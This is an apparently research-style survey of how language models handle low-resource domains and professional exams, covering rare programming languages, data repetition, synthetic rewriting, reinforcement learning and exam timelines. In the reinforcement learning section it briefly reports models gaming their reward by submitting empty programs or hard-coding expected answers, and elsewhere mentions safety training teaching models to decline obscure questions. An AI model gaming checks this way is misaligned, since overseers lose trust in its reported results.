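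Some weaker agents had the right strategy but couldn't build the tools to carry it out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems when given written advice to use generators, but it solved 64 when given a library of helper code. Haiku 4.5 solved only seven with the same library.

The low scores without an interpreter don't prove that scarce data was the cause, because these languages are also awkward to write. The scores also don't closely follow the number of repositories. Whitespace has more repositories than Befunge-98, but no model could write a valid Whitespace program in one attempt. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that proving the cause would require an invented language and control over how much of it a model trained on.

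### Code that companies keep private

Some industrial languages are widely used but have little public code. Factories use programmable logic controllers, small computers that repeatedly read sensors, run a program and set motors and valves. Companies keep much of the code for these controllers private, and *Converting IEC 61131-3 LD into SFC Using Large Language Model* (2025) describes a resulting shortage of public datasets.

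Current models nevertheless write short controller programs fairly well. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 301 tasks in Structured Text, a common controller language. They ran each program beside a reference version and compared the outputs after every scan (one cycle of reading sensors and setting outputs). GPT-5.5 was the best at writing a program in one attempt. Its code compiled (could be translated into a form that runs) for 96.7% of the tasks and was correct for 84.4%.

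These figures probably overstate the models' ability. Most of the reference programs came from public code, which the models may have trained on, and half had 29 lines or fewer. Across all eight models, 87% of programs were correct when the reference had at most 20 lines, but only 49% when it had more than 80. Structured Text also resembles Pascal, an older language with plenty of public code. The study didn't include the same tasks in Python, so its results can't show how much the shortage of controller code matters.

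Results were less encouraging in *PLCWorld* (2026), a test with simulated factory equipment, where a compiler rejected 979 of 2,200 model-written programs in Structured Text. The compiler was a second check on the benchmark's own system, so some rejected programs might run on other software.

The evidence on COBOL, which many banks still run on private systems, is older. *COBOLAssist* (2026) cites an early result on COBOLEval, a set of COBOL problems with hidden tests. A specialised model with 34 billion parameters solved 10.3% of the problems, and GPT-4 solved fewer. Newer models may do much better.

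### What running the code repairs

A model can fail in a rare language because it doesn't know the syntax or the available functions and libraries, or because the tools don't reveal its mistakes. Running the code helps most with syntax, since a compiler usually reports where the syntax is wrong.

A program can have correct syntax and still be wrong. Chen and colleagues adapted an existing method in which the model plans its program and then uses compiler errors to repair it. Averaged over the eight models, the share of programs that compiled rose from 84.9% to 90.5%, but the share that were correct stayed about the same (74.6% before and 74.4% after).

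Missing library knowledge is harder to repair this way. When Cassano and colleagues examined Codex's failures in four languages, the most common error before a program ran was using a name that didn't exist, such as an invented function or a Python word in another language. An error message can show that a function doesn't exist, but often not which one to use instead. The model may need documentation or examples for that, especially with a company's private library. Short exercises need few libraries, so the tests above probably understate this problem.

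Feedback on code for industrial controllers is often weak. One GPT-4o program was supposed to shift four bits by one place and put a new bit at the front, but it copied in the new bit before moving the old ones, so the new bit spread to all four places. The program compiled, and its final outputs were correct because a later reset had cleared the error. Chen and colleagues found 157 programs from five models that ran but gave a wrong output at some point, and checking only the final outputs would have missed 98 of them. Mistakes like the one with the four bits don't come from unfamiliar syntax, and a model could make them in Python too.

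A model can partly make up for weak feedback by writing its own tests. Chen and colleagues had each model write tests, produce five programs, repair those that didn't compile and choose the one that did best on the tests. This raised the average share of correct programs from 74.6% to 83.3%, partly because each model had five tries. GPT-5.5 gained only 2.3 percentage points.

Agents' results in rare programming languages probably overstate how well models do in other domains with equally little text. An agent can run its code and use the error messages to fix it, but few domains outside programming and mathematics offer such quick feedback. A model answering a question about ferret medicine, for example, can't test a drug dose before recommending it.

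## How developers improve a domain that has little web text

An interpreter helped agents solve the Brainfuck problems. In domains without a similar tool, a developer who wants to improve a model has to change the text it trains on, train it further on practice tasks, or give it documents to read while it answers.

### Training on the same text more often

The simplest method is upweighting, which for a small source soon means repeating documents. Repetition is more common with larger models because they train on more tokens. Developers can usually find more web text but not more veterinary textbooks, so the textbooks' share falls unless developers repeat them.

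Repeating the same text in training works well for the first few passes. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) cites research from 2023 in which about four passes over a dataset were as useful as the same amount of new text. With more passes, the model eventually overfits, getting better at predicting the exact wording of the repeated pages and worse at predicting other text on the subject. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), this damage grows faster than the number of repeats and is worse when the model is large compared with the amount of unique text.

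Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, tested how many times a model should train on the same text from code, mathematics, Wikipedia or medicine. They took text from one domain, equal to 2.5% to 10% of a model's training tokens, and repeated it up to seven times, with ordinary web text making up the rest. The loss on unseen mathematical text was lowest after about five passes, and the other domains reached their best result after fewer. The best number of passes tended to be higher in domains where the models had lower loss (a correlation of −0.94), but four domains are weak evidence for a general rule.

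The best number of passes also rose slightly with model size. Earlier experiments found that larger models overfit more easily, but those experiments kept the amount of data fixed, whereas Li and colleagues gave larger models proportionally more text, including more unique text from the domain. A scarce domain falls between these two cases, because developers can find more web text for a larger model but no more text about the domain.

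A small trial run can hide the overfitting that comes from repeating a domain's text too often. Suppose a domain has 1 billion tokens and makes up 1% of the mixture. A trial run of 100 billion tokens uses the domain's text once, but a full run of 10 trillion tokens with the same mixture uses it 100 times and may overfit badly.

If a fact appears once in the textbooks, five passes also expose the model to it only five times, far fewer than Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed to reach capacity.

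Upweighting one domain also reduces the share of training text from other domains. When Gu and colleagues raised the share of invented biographies to 30% of the text for a model with 410 million parameters, its average accuracy on five general tests was 2.1 percentage points lower than that of a model trained on no biographies. It still recalled the biographies no better than by guessing. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on rare programming languages in which upweighting during pretraining helped only slightly and further training on the same public code hardly helped.

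### Training on fewer facts or shorter versions of them

A developer who can't increase a domain's share of the training data can still repeat each fact more often by including fewer facts. Gu and colleagues tried this with 1.28 million invented biographies, which made up 20% of the training text for a 410-million-parameter model. They dropped some biographies at random and repeated the rest more often to keep the share at 20%. The exposure counts below are estimates based on the length of the training run.

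| Biographies used | Exposures to each | Facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million | about 50 | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | about 80 | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | about 90 | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | about 100 | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | about 200 | 23.5% |

Guessing would score about 0.4%, so the model learned almost nothing from the full set. The scores appear to cover all 1.28 million people, including those whose biographies the researchers dropped. If so, the model trained on a quarter of the biographies could have scored about 25% at most, and it learned more than 90% of the facts it trained on.

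Dropping some biographies increased how often each remaining one came up per token of training, which is the frequency used in the threshold law. When the researchers instead trained on the full set for four times as long, each biography also got about 200 exposures, but recall stayed near zero, so the total number of exposures can't explain the result.

The method also worked on real text, the opening paragraphs of about 275,000 Wikipedia biographies with ten paraphrases of each. With the biographies' share of the pretraining data held at 10%, dropping half of them roughly quadrupled the number of facts the model learned.

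A developer can also keep every biography and add a short restatement of each, in this case a line with the person's name, birth date and occupation. Because these lines are so short, adding restatements equal to 10% of the original tokens about doubled how often each fact appeared, and the model learned about four times as many facts. Adding 30% tripled the frequency, and the model learned about 20 times as many. Biographies and restatements together still made up 10% of the mixture.

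Such large multiples are possible because recall rises steeply around the threshold frequency, so a fact just below it needs to appear only slightly more often. Recall also starts from a very low base. A fact far below the threshold might gain nothing. The developer also has to choose what to leave out, because a model can't learn about people whose biographies it never trains on, and a line with a birth date and occupation doesn't help it learn where someone went to school.

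### Rewriting a small collection in many ways

Repeating a page many times leads to overfitting, but a developer can have a language model write many different pages that contain the same facts. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, tested this on 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. Their method, EntiGraph, has GPT-4 list the people, places and concepts in each text, then write about how pairs and triples of them relate in that text. A short list produces many combinations, so the method yielded 455 million tokens, about 350 for each original token.

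The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the synthetic text and gave it multiple-choice questions about the originals, which it couldn't consult. Its accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2% (guessing would give 25%). Training on the original texts alone made the model slightly worse. Training on simple paraphrases worked less well than EntiGraph, and each additional batch of paraphrases helped less than the one before. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the same point about repeated rephrasing.

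It may seem odd that a model can learn more from text that contains no new facts. Yang and colleagues suggest that the synthetic text spells out connections that the original only implies. If one passage relates A to B and another relates B to C, EntiGraph may produce a page about A and C. They describe the result with a formula for the share of possible connections that the model knows after an amount $t$ of synthetic text:

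$$\text{Acc}(t)\approx p+C\left(1-\sum_k \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\right)$$

Here $p$ is the share of connections that the original states directly, and $C$ determines how many more a reader could deduce from it. Connections turn up in the synthetic text at different rates, and $\mu(k)$ is the fraction that turn up at rate $a_k$. As $t$ grows, the sum shrinks towards zero and accuracy levels off at $p+C$. The formula fits the measured scores well, although a curve with this many adjustable parameters would fit many results. The ceiling is more useful than the fit, because rewriting cannot supply a drug dose that the original leaves out.

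In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had the model generate ways to study each document, such as putting events on a timeline, and then write new text in each of those ways. They compared this with simpler methods, using about 4 billion words of training text for each. One test covered obscure facts from Wikipedia, and the other covered facts from companies' financial reports.

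| Llama 3.1 8B | Obscure Wikipedia facts | Facts from financial reports |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| No further training, document supplied | 65.9% | 84.7% |

In a sample of 100 questions, the synthetic questions and answers covered slightly more of the answers than Active Reading's texts did. But Active Reading produced more varied texts from a given document, and Lin and colleagues think this explains why it worked better. The method also doesn't need a stronger model to write the texts. The 8-billion-parameter model learned at least as much from text it had written itself as from text written by a 70-billion-parameter model.

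These scores are for a model that studied only the documents it needed for the test. Those Wikipedia articles were about 0.1% of the encyclopedia. When the researchers added up to 16 times as many other articles, the model recalled far fewer of the tested facts. Recall recovered when they used larger parameter updates and mixed in much more ordinary pretraining text, even though the test articles' share of the mixture dropped from 80% to 2.5%. They don't know why the ordinary text helped. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the threshold law, since 2.5% for so few articles may still be well above the threshold for a model of that size.

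They then applied the method to 6 million Wikipedia articles. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model, WikiExpert, scored 23.5% on SimpleQA, compared with 7.3% for the model they started from. It beat Llama 3.1 405B, which has about 50 times as many parameters and scored 17.1%. Its advantage was limited to obscure facts, as the larger model did much better on the more ordinary questions in TriviaQA (82.7% to 68.5%). WikiExpert also needed 8 trillion tokens of further training, about half as many as the original Llama 3 models trained on. A developer can therefore teach a small model rare facts without making it larger, but this takes a lot of training if the collection is the size of Wikipedia.

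### Using tests to filter synthetic code

A model trained on little text in a language will write poor examples of it, but for programming languages, software can discard the bad ones. *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs* (2023) describes MultiPL-T, a method that starts with good functions in a common language such as Python. A model writes tests for each function and tries to translate the function into the rare language. An ordinary program translates the tests, which are much easier to translate than the functions, and the method keeps only the translated functions that pass. Training on these functions produced the best results at the time on Racket, OCaml, Lua, R and Julia.

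The filter can only select from what the model writes. According to Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues, about 30% of the functions had a working translation after 50 to 100 attempts, and the method discarded the rest. The functions it keeps therefore tend to be the easier ones. Someone also has to write a program that translates the tests for each new language, and some kinds of Python data have no natural equivalent in other languages.

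### Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to check the answers, but no example solutions. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues built a reinforcement learning system for rare programming languages. They rewrote existing programming problems so that each solution reads input and prints an answer, which lets one checker test solutions in any language. To add a language, a developer writes a few lines specifying how to install it and run its programs.

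During training, the model makes 32 attempts at each problem. An attempt gets a reward $R_i$ of 1 if its output is correct and 0 otherwise. The system then compares it with the rest of the group:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive score more likely and those with a negative score less likely. If one attempt in 32 succeeds, it gets a score of about 5.5, and each failure gets about −0.2. If all 32 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

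The model must therefore succeed occasionally before training can begin. The researchers found that a success rate of 0.09% was enough. At that rate, if all problems were equally hard, the model would solve about one in 35 at least once in 32 attempts. When a model's success rate started near zero, they added advice about the language to the prompt. For OCaml and Fortran, they got this advice by showing OpenAI's o3 some of the model's failed programs, which took an hour per language.

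After this training, a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters performed about as well in Lua, Julia, R, OCaml and Fortran as other open models with 16 to 70 billion. Fortran makes up 0.07% of the largest public collection of code, compared with 3.56% for Python. This kind of training can apparently make up for some of the missing text in such languages.

The checker has to be strict. When the researchers also rewarded programs that ran without errors but gave the wrong output, models learned to submit empty programs. When they based the reward only on the tests included with the problem, models copied the expected answers into their code.

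The Agnostics experiments don't show whether this training adds knowledge or helps the model use what it learned in pretraining. A reward indicates only whether an attempt worked, so the model has to produce the right syntax itself. That suggests most of the gain comes from making rare successes common. All five languages also appear in public training text, so the models had probably trained on some of each. But a model can guess a function name that works and learn to use it regularly, which in practice is new knowledge.

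Evidence from factual questions also suggests that post-training mostly improves access to knowledge a model already has. Reasoning helped the models that Calderon and colleagues tested to recall facts they had stored, but it can't recover facts they never stored. Post-training can also make stored knowledge harder to retrieve. Badhe and colleagues describe how training for helpfulness and safety can teach a model to hedge or decline when a question is obscure, because the training penalizes a wrong answer more than no answer.

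### Paying experts to write what the web lacks

Developers can also commission new text from experts in the field. Unlike the other methods, this can supply facts that no document contains. Badhe and colleagues point out that diagnostic workflows, legal procedures and technical practices are often poorly documented, and an experienced practitioner could write many of them down. Experts can also write practice tasks and grade the model's attempts, which extends reinforcement learning to questions whose answers no program can check.

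Developers may need only a modest amount of text. Yang and colleagues used a collection of roughly a million words. At 500 words an hour, one person could write that much in 2,000 hours, or about a working year, and a model could then rewrite it in hundreds of ways. For a profession with many potential customers, a year of an expert's time is a small expense.

Finding the experts is often the harder part. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues complain that few people can write good examples in rare programming languages or build the training environments for them. Outsiders can't easily tell how much commissioned writing has improved the leading models, because their developers keep the training data secret.

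### Supplying the document when the model answers

All these methods change the model's parameters. The alternative is to supply the relevant document when it is needed. In retrieval, a search program picks passages from a collection and adds them to the prompt.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues tested retrieval with the GPT-Neo models. For each question, they gave the models three Wikipedia paragraphs chosen by BM25, a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. The models did better than they had from memory at every level of rarity, and they improved most on rare facts, where their accuracy was no longer especially low. One good paragraph could thus replace many training documents. However, BM25 found the answer somewhat less often when few documents mentioned the fact.

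Yang and colleagues compared memory and reading on their 265 texts:

| Model | From memory | With the text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.5% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph training | 56.2% | 62.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 44.8% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 51.3% | 86.1% |

The Llama models received passages chosen by a search program, while the GPT models received the whole text, so their scores aren't perfectly comparable. The search found the right text 99.6% of the time, so Llama's remaining errors mostly came from getting the wrong part of that text or failing to understand it. EntiGraph training gave Llama most of the improvement that it got from reading the passages, but added only about two points when Llama could read them too.

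GPT-4 recalled less of these texts than the small Llama model did after its special training, but it did far better when given the text. If stronger models generally make better use of documents, performance in a domain with good manuals can improve with each new model, even if the domain's share of the training data stays the same.

Giving a model documents seems to work better for facts than for unfamiliar skills. Documentation reduced syntax errors only slightly in Giagnorio and colleagues' tests of new programming languages. People usually have to practise as well as read the manual, and reinforcement learning or an interpreter can give a model that practice.

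### Which domains get this effort

A domain's share of the web is partly an accident of what people like to write about. Once developers use these methods, its place in the order also depends on what they expect customers to pay for. Fortran is rare in public code, but scientists still use it for large calculations, so a developer may have good reason to build practice tasks for it. A manufacturer can rewrite its own service manuals for training or have a model search them, without waiting for anyone to put them on the web. Ferret medicine is a smaller market, but a vet who owns a book of drug doses can supply the relevant page. (Developers may also lower a domain's share on purpose, as when they remove hazardous text.)

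These choices make web share a less reliable guide to when models will reach human level in a domain, especially where the knowledge is already written down or where software can check the work. They help much less with knowledge that practitioners have never written down, such as how a failing bearing sounds to an experienced mechanic. A developer has no document to rewrite or retrieve, and no program that can check the answer. Someone would first have to pay mechanics to describe or record what they hear, and some of what they know may be hard to put into words.

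## The order in which models reached professional standards

A profession's share of the web may affect when models reach human level in it. The difficulty of its exams, the amount of arithmetic in them and how soon researchers test a model on them may also affect the date. Exams are still useful for working out the order, because most have a pass mark set for human candidates.

### When models first passed

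Medicine seems to have come first. In December 2022, Liévin, Hother and colleagues reported in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* that OpenAI's Codex scored 60.2% on the licensing-exam questions in MedQA, against a pass mark of 60%. The test had 1,273 questions, so Codex passed by two or three. The researchers had it answer each question 100 times and took the most common answer. With a simpler method, it scored 52.9%.

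Models reached the professional standard in law within months. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) reports that GPT-3.5 failed the multiple-choice half of the bar exam in December 2022, and estimates that candidates in many states need 58% to 62% on that half to pass. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, passed the whole exam.

In finance, the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification has three exams of increasing difficulty. The CFA Institute keeps its pass marks secret, as *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025) points out, so researchers have to estimate them. *Can GPT models be Financial Analysts?* (2023) relied partly on reports that some people passed Level I with 60.8% in 2019 and 66.7% in 2021, and suggested aiming for about 70%.

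*Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested old and new models on recent mock exams, using similar thresholds. GPT-4 passed Level I. It passed Level II with 69.9% when told to reason step by step, but scored 55.7% without that instruction. On Level III, its best average was 62.0%, one point short of the threshold. GPT-4o passed Level III with 67.8%, although it had failed in an earlier study that used different mock exams.

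Researchers have also tested models on specialist medical exams. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) compared two models with 1,255 American residents on a 2021 plastic surgery training exam. GPT-3.5 scored at the 3rd percentile and GPT-4 at the 97th. In *GPT-4 passes most of the 297 written Polish Board Certification Examinations*, Pokrywka, Kaczmarek and Gorzelańczyk (2024) tested models on exams in 57 specialties. GPT-3.5 failed all 297 exams, and a January 2024 version of GPT-4 passed 222.

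For actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers and pension funds, the evidence is much more recent. *INS-ActBench* (2026) found that commercial models outscored human experts on exam-style knowledge questions, but it doesn't establish which model was first to do so.

The table gives the earliest model known to have reached each standard, which may not be the first that could have.

| Exam | Human standard | Model | Released | Result | Source |
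|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing questions | Pass mark, 60% | Codex, with 100 answers per question | 2022 | 60.2% | Liévin and colleagues |
| US medical licensing questions | Expert score, 87% | Best model at the time | By November 2023 | 90.2% | *AgentClinic* |
| US bar exam | Pass | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 298 out of 400 | OpenAI |
| CFA Level I | Estimated pass: 70% overall, 60% in each topic | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 73.3% to 80.9% | Patel and colleagues |
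| CFA Level II | Estimated pass: 60% overall, 50% in each topic | GPT-4, reasoning step by step | March 2023 | 69.9% | Patel and colleagues |
| CFA Level III | Estimated pass: 63% | GPT-4o | May 2024 | 67.8% | Patel and colleagues |
| Plastic surgery training exam | Typical US resident | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 97th percentile | *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* |
| Polish specialist medical exams | Pass most of them | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 222 of 297 with a later version | Pokrywka and colleagues |
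| Actuarial knowledge | Human actuaries | Commercial models | By July 2026 | Above the experts | *INS-ActBench* |
| US accountancy (CPA) | Pass | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None |
| Patent attorney | Pass | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None |
| US engineering licence | Pass | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None |

The last three fields may not belong at the end of the order. *GPT as Knowledge Worker* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on accountancy in January 2023, but its results don't identify the first model to pass every section of the CPA exam. For patents, *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations* (2025) used the European pre-examination, which covers only foundational knowledge and the reading of patent claims. *Can AI Master Construction Management (CM)?* (2025) studied a field close to engineering, but the field's certificate is not an engineering licence.

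### GPT-4's other exam results

GPT-4's results on the longer list of exams below were much less even than they look in the table, where five of the dates are March 2023 and models seem to have reached human level in several professions together. Where a percentile is missing, OpenAI didn't give one.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | 213 out of 400 | 298 out of 400 | About 90th |
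| Law school admission (LSAT) | 149 | 163 | About 88th |
| SAT reading and writing | 670 out of 800 | 710 out of 800 | About 93rd |
| SAT mathematics | 590 out of 800 | 700 out of 800 | About 89th |
| Graduate admission (GRE), verbal | 154 out of 170 | 169 out of 170 | About 99th |
| GRE, quantitative | 147 out of 170 | 163 out of 170 | About 80th |
| GRE, writing | 4 out of 6 | 4 out of 6 | About 54th |
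| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 43 out of 150 | 87 out of 150 | 99th to 100th |
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 24 out of 60 | 36 out of 60 | Not given |
| Doctors' self-assessment questions | 53% | 75% | Not given |
| AMC 10 mathematics contest | 36 out of 150 | 30 out of 150 | 6th to 12th |
| AMC 12 mathematics contest | 30 out of 150 | 60 out of 150 | 45th to 66th |
| Codeforces programming contests | Rating of 260 | Rating of 392 | Below 5th |
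| LeetCode programming problems, hard | 0 out of 45 | 3 out of 45 | Not given |

GPT-4 also took 15 Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American students take at the end of secondary school for university credit. It got the top grade, 5, in nine, including biology, economics and US history. It got 4 in calculus, chemistry, physics and world history. In English language and English literature, it got 2, the same as GPT-3.5, and its literature score was between the 8th and 22nd percentiles.

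A shortage of text is unlikely to explain these weak results. The web is full of novels and essays about them, and GPT-3.5's tokenizer suggests that OpenAI cared about code. GPT-4 did badly when it had to write a good essay or find a long chain of original steps. It solved 31 of 41 easy LeetCode problems but almost none of the hard ones, even though both use the same programming languages.

The wine exams fit the data-share explanation better. GPT-3.5 scored 80% on the introductory sommelier theory questions, 58% on the certified level and 46% on the advanced level. GPT-4 scored 92%, 86% and 77%. It improved more at the higher levels, as we would expect if better models learn rarer facts, since the advanced questions presumably cover more obscure regions and grapes. But the advanced exam is also harder for people, and nobody has counted how often its answers appear in the training text.

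OpenAI didn't train GPT-4 specifically for these exams, but it found some of the questions in the training data. It searched the data for three random 50-character strings from each question, then scored each exam again without the matching questions and reported the lower of the two scores. Removing the matches made little difference, though a search for exact strings can miss reworded questions.

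### How the bar exam percentile changed

GPT-4's bar exam score got the most publicity, but its percentile was among the least certain. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the claimed 90th percentile roughly matches a chart from the February 2019 Illinois bar exam.

February is a bad month for this comparison, since most people who take the exam then have already failed it. In February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 Illinois candidates were repeating it. The median score is about 264 in February and 282 in July. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with three other groups:

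| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| People taking it for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed and could become attorneys | 45th | 69th | 15th |

To get the last two rows, he assumed that first-time scores follow a bell curve and estimated its average and spread from published figures. Let $F(x)$ be the share of first-time candidates who score below $x$, $s$ be GPT-4's score and $c$ be the pass mark. GPT-4's percentile among first-time candidates is $F(s)$. Among those who passed, it is

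$$\frac{F(s)-F(c)}{1-F(c)}$$

If 62% of first-time candidates score below GPT-4 and 30% fail (the second figure is invented), GPT-4 outscores 32 of the 70 people in every hundred who pass, or about 46% of them. The same score therefore drops from the 62nd percentile to about the 46th when the people who failed are excluded.

The essay results are also doubtful because, according to Chicago-Kent's *Just the Beginning*, the researchers who ran the exam graded GPT-4's essays themselves. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned their essay grading. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers reject his conclusion about the percentile.

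None of this changes the date in the table, because GPT-4 passed the exam whichever group we compare it with. The date would be later if human level meant the typical qualified attorney, because GPT-4 scored slightly below that standard overall and far below it on essays.

A passing score corresponds to different percentiles in different professions. In Illinois, 68% of candidates passed a recent July bar exam. The ten-year average pass rate for CFA Level I is 41%, according to *THaLLE* (2024), and 34% of candidates passed the construction management exam in spring 2024. A model that just passes CFA Level I has therefore outscored about 59% of candidates, while one that just passes the July bar exam has outscored about 32%. Raising the legal standard to the 59th percentile would make the two more comparable. GPT-4 would still have met that standard on Martínez's figures for July and first-time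 candidates, so the difference in pass rates doesn't explain why models reached the professional standard in law and CFA Level I at the same time.

### Medical exams in other countries

Medicine is a good profession for comparing languages because much of its content is the same everywhere and most countries require doctors to pass exams. If a language's share of pretraining data determined the order, models should have passed these exams first in English and much later in languages with little text.

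The Polish results don't clearly show such a delay, because the exams probably differ in difficulty as well as language. Codex, a model from the GPT-3.5 series, passed the American licensing questions, while GPT-3.5 failed all 297 Polish exams. But the Polish exams are for doctors finishing their specialist training, so they should be harder than a general licensing exam. GPT-3.5 also did very badly on the plastic surgery exam, which was in English. GPT-4 did well on that exam and passed most of the Polish ones, so any delay due to language was probably shorter than the time between the two models' releases.

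Scores on the Polish specialty exams vary widely even though the language is the same. The January 2024 version of GPT-4 scored 73% to 79% on the dermatology exams, 53% to 63% on diabetes and 50% to 55% on children's dentistry. Diabetes must be one of the most written-about diseases in the world, but its exam may be harder, or it may cover Polish guidelines that few documents describe. Nobody has measured how much training text each specialty has, so the scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

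MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, allows a comparison with the American questions because both are in English. Codex scored 62.7% on MedMCQA in 2022, above the pass mark of 50%, so models passed the Indian and American questions at about the same time. They have since exceeded the expert score on the American questions but not on the Indian ones. MedMCQA questions usually ask for a single fact, according to *From Small to Large*, whereas the American questions describe a patient. This could explain the difference, because a model can reason from a description even if it doesn't recall the relevant fact directly. The expert scores may also come from groups that aren't comparable.

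Pokrywka and colleagues mention other tests in Chinese, Korean, Japanese and Spanish. Passes from separate studies wouldn't be enough to tell whether the order follows each language's share of pretraining data, because each country sets its own pass mark and researchers start testing at different times. A better study would give the same series of models every country's exam from the same year.

It would also need an exam in a low-resource language, which may be hard to find. Nigeria, for example, examines its doctors in English, not Yoruba. The nearest substitute is a translated exam. On one, Claude models took at least a year longer to reach a particular score in Yoruba than in English. So it's reasonable to expect a delay in the languages with the least text, but there is little evidence that well-documented languages such as Polish lag behind English.

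### Whether data share explains the order

Measured shares exist only for very broad subjects, not for accountancy, actuarial work, patents or engineering. In Wettig and colleagues' cleaned crawl, finance and business had slightly more text than health and over twice as much as crime and law. If share determined the order, models should have reached professional standards in finance first. After the FineWeb-Edu filter, health had by far the most text of the three, which fits medicine's early pass better. Whether share explains the order therefore depends on which of these two versions OpenAI's training text more closely resembled, and OpenAI hasn't said.

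Medicine's lead also depends on Codex having been allowed more than one answer per question. With only one, it would probably have failed, and the first medical pass might have come at nearly the same time as the first legal one.

#### Calculation

Early models were weak at the calculations in CFA exams, but Patel and colleagues found that this weakness has largely disappeared. GPT-5 and Grok 4 made almost no mistakes in quantitative methods. The leading models now do worst in ethics, which involves no calculation. Their error rates there were 17% to 21% on Level II, or only four or five mistakes on about 24 questions. Better reasoning is a more likely cause of the improvement in calculation than a sudden increase in financial text.

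*Large Language Models Acing Chartered Accountancy* (2025) found a similar pattern when it tested six models on India's accountancy exams. At the intermediate level, the models scored 67% to 93% in auditing and ethics, 47% to 73% in company law, 20% to 47% in cost accounting and 20% to 40% in taxation. They did better in company law, which depends on Indian rules but needs little arithmetic, than in cost accounting, which is mostly arithmetic. This suggests that calculation was a bigger obstacle than local knowledge. However, each subject seems to have had only about 15 questions, and current reasoning models would probably do much better.

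#### Question format

Multiple-choice questions make an early pass easier. *From Small to Large* tested 14 models on medical questions, and their average accuracy dropped from 82.3% with answer options to 50.9% without them. People would also find the questions harder without options, so we can't compare the lower score with a pass mark that assumes four options. But the size of the drop suggests that fields with multiple-choice exams may appear earlier in the table than equally difficult fields with written exams.

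Written answers make up half of CFA Level III, the last of the dated CFA passes. Patel and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini to grade those answers and warn that language model graders may prefer longer answers. The written format may therefore have delayed the pass, while the grading method may have made it easier.

#### Leaked questions

A model may have trained on the exam questions. To look for signs of this, *From Small to Large* showed models only the answer options and had them guess the question. The best models reconstructed about one question in four. Their accuracy held up on the questions they couldn't reconstruct, so memorised questions probably don't account for most of their scores. The evidence is indirect, since a model can sometimes work out a question from unusual options and can fail to reconstruct one it trained on.

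All 14 models also scored lower on MedBullets, a set of clinical questions posted since April 2022, than on the older MedQA questions, by 5.5 to 16.2 percentage points. MedBullets may just be harder. In software testing, *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) changed the questions while trying to preserve what they tested, and the best models' scores fell.

How many exam questions leak into the training data depends partly on the domain's share of that data, because popular exams have more practice material online. Thousands of pages of bar exam preparation could help a model pass the exam without teaching it much about a lawyer's work.

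#### Images

Images don't seem to explain much of GPT-4's record. OpenAI gave it most exams both with and without the images, and many scores were identical, including its 298 on the bar exam. One of the largest gains was on the GRE quantitative exam, where images raised its score from about the 62nd percentile to the 80th, but its AMC 10 score was lower with them. OpenAI described the images in words for written questions, so these figures understate how much lacking vision would lower a model's scores. Images could matter more for patents, since the section of the European exam on patent claims requires interpreting drawings.

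#### When researchers ran the test

Actuaries appear late in the table partly because researchers tested their field late. *ActuBench* (2026) claims to be the first English-language test of models based on the international actuarial syllabus. Fifty models took it, and an open model with 120 billion parameters answered 97% of the hardest multiple-choice questions correctly. When models do that well on a new test, earlier ones might have passed too. (A language model generated the questions, so a high score isn't the same as passing a real actuarial exam.)

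A ranking of professions by when models reached the professional standard partly reflects how interested researchers were in each profession. They were probably more interested in professions with more public text, which would make data share look like a better predictor than it is. Researchers can correct some of this bias by testing old models, as Patel and colleagues did with GPT-4 in 2025.

### From exams to paid work

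In *INS-ActBench*, the commercial models that beat experts on actuarial knowledge did worse than the experts on case studies and on practical work with tools. A general shortage of text about actuarial science can't explain the difference, because all of these tests covered that subject. The models may still lack text that shows actuaries at work, because insurers keep most of it private.

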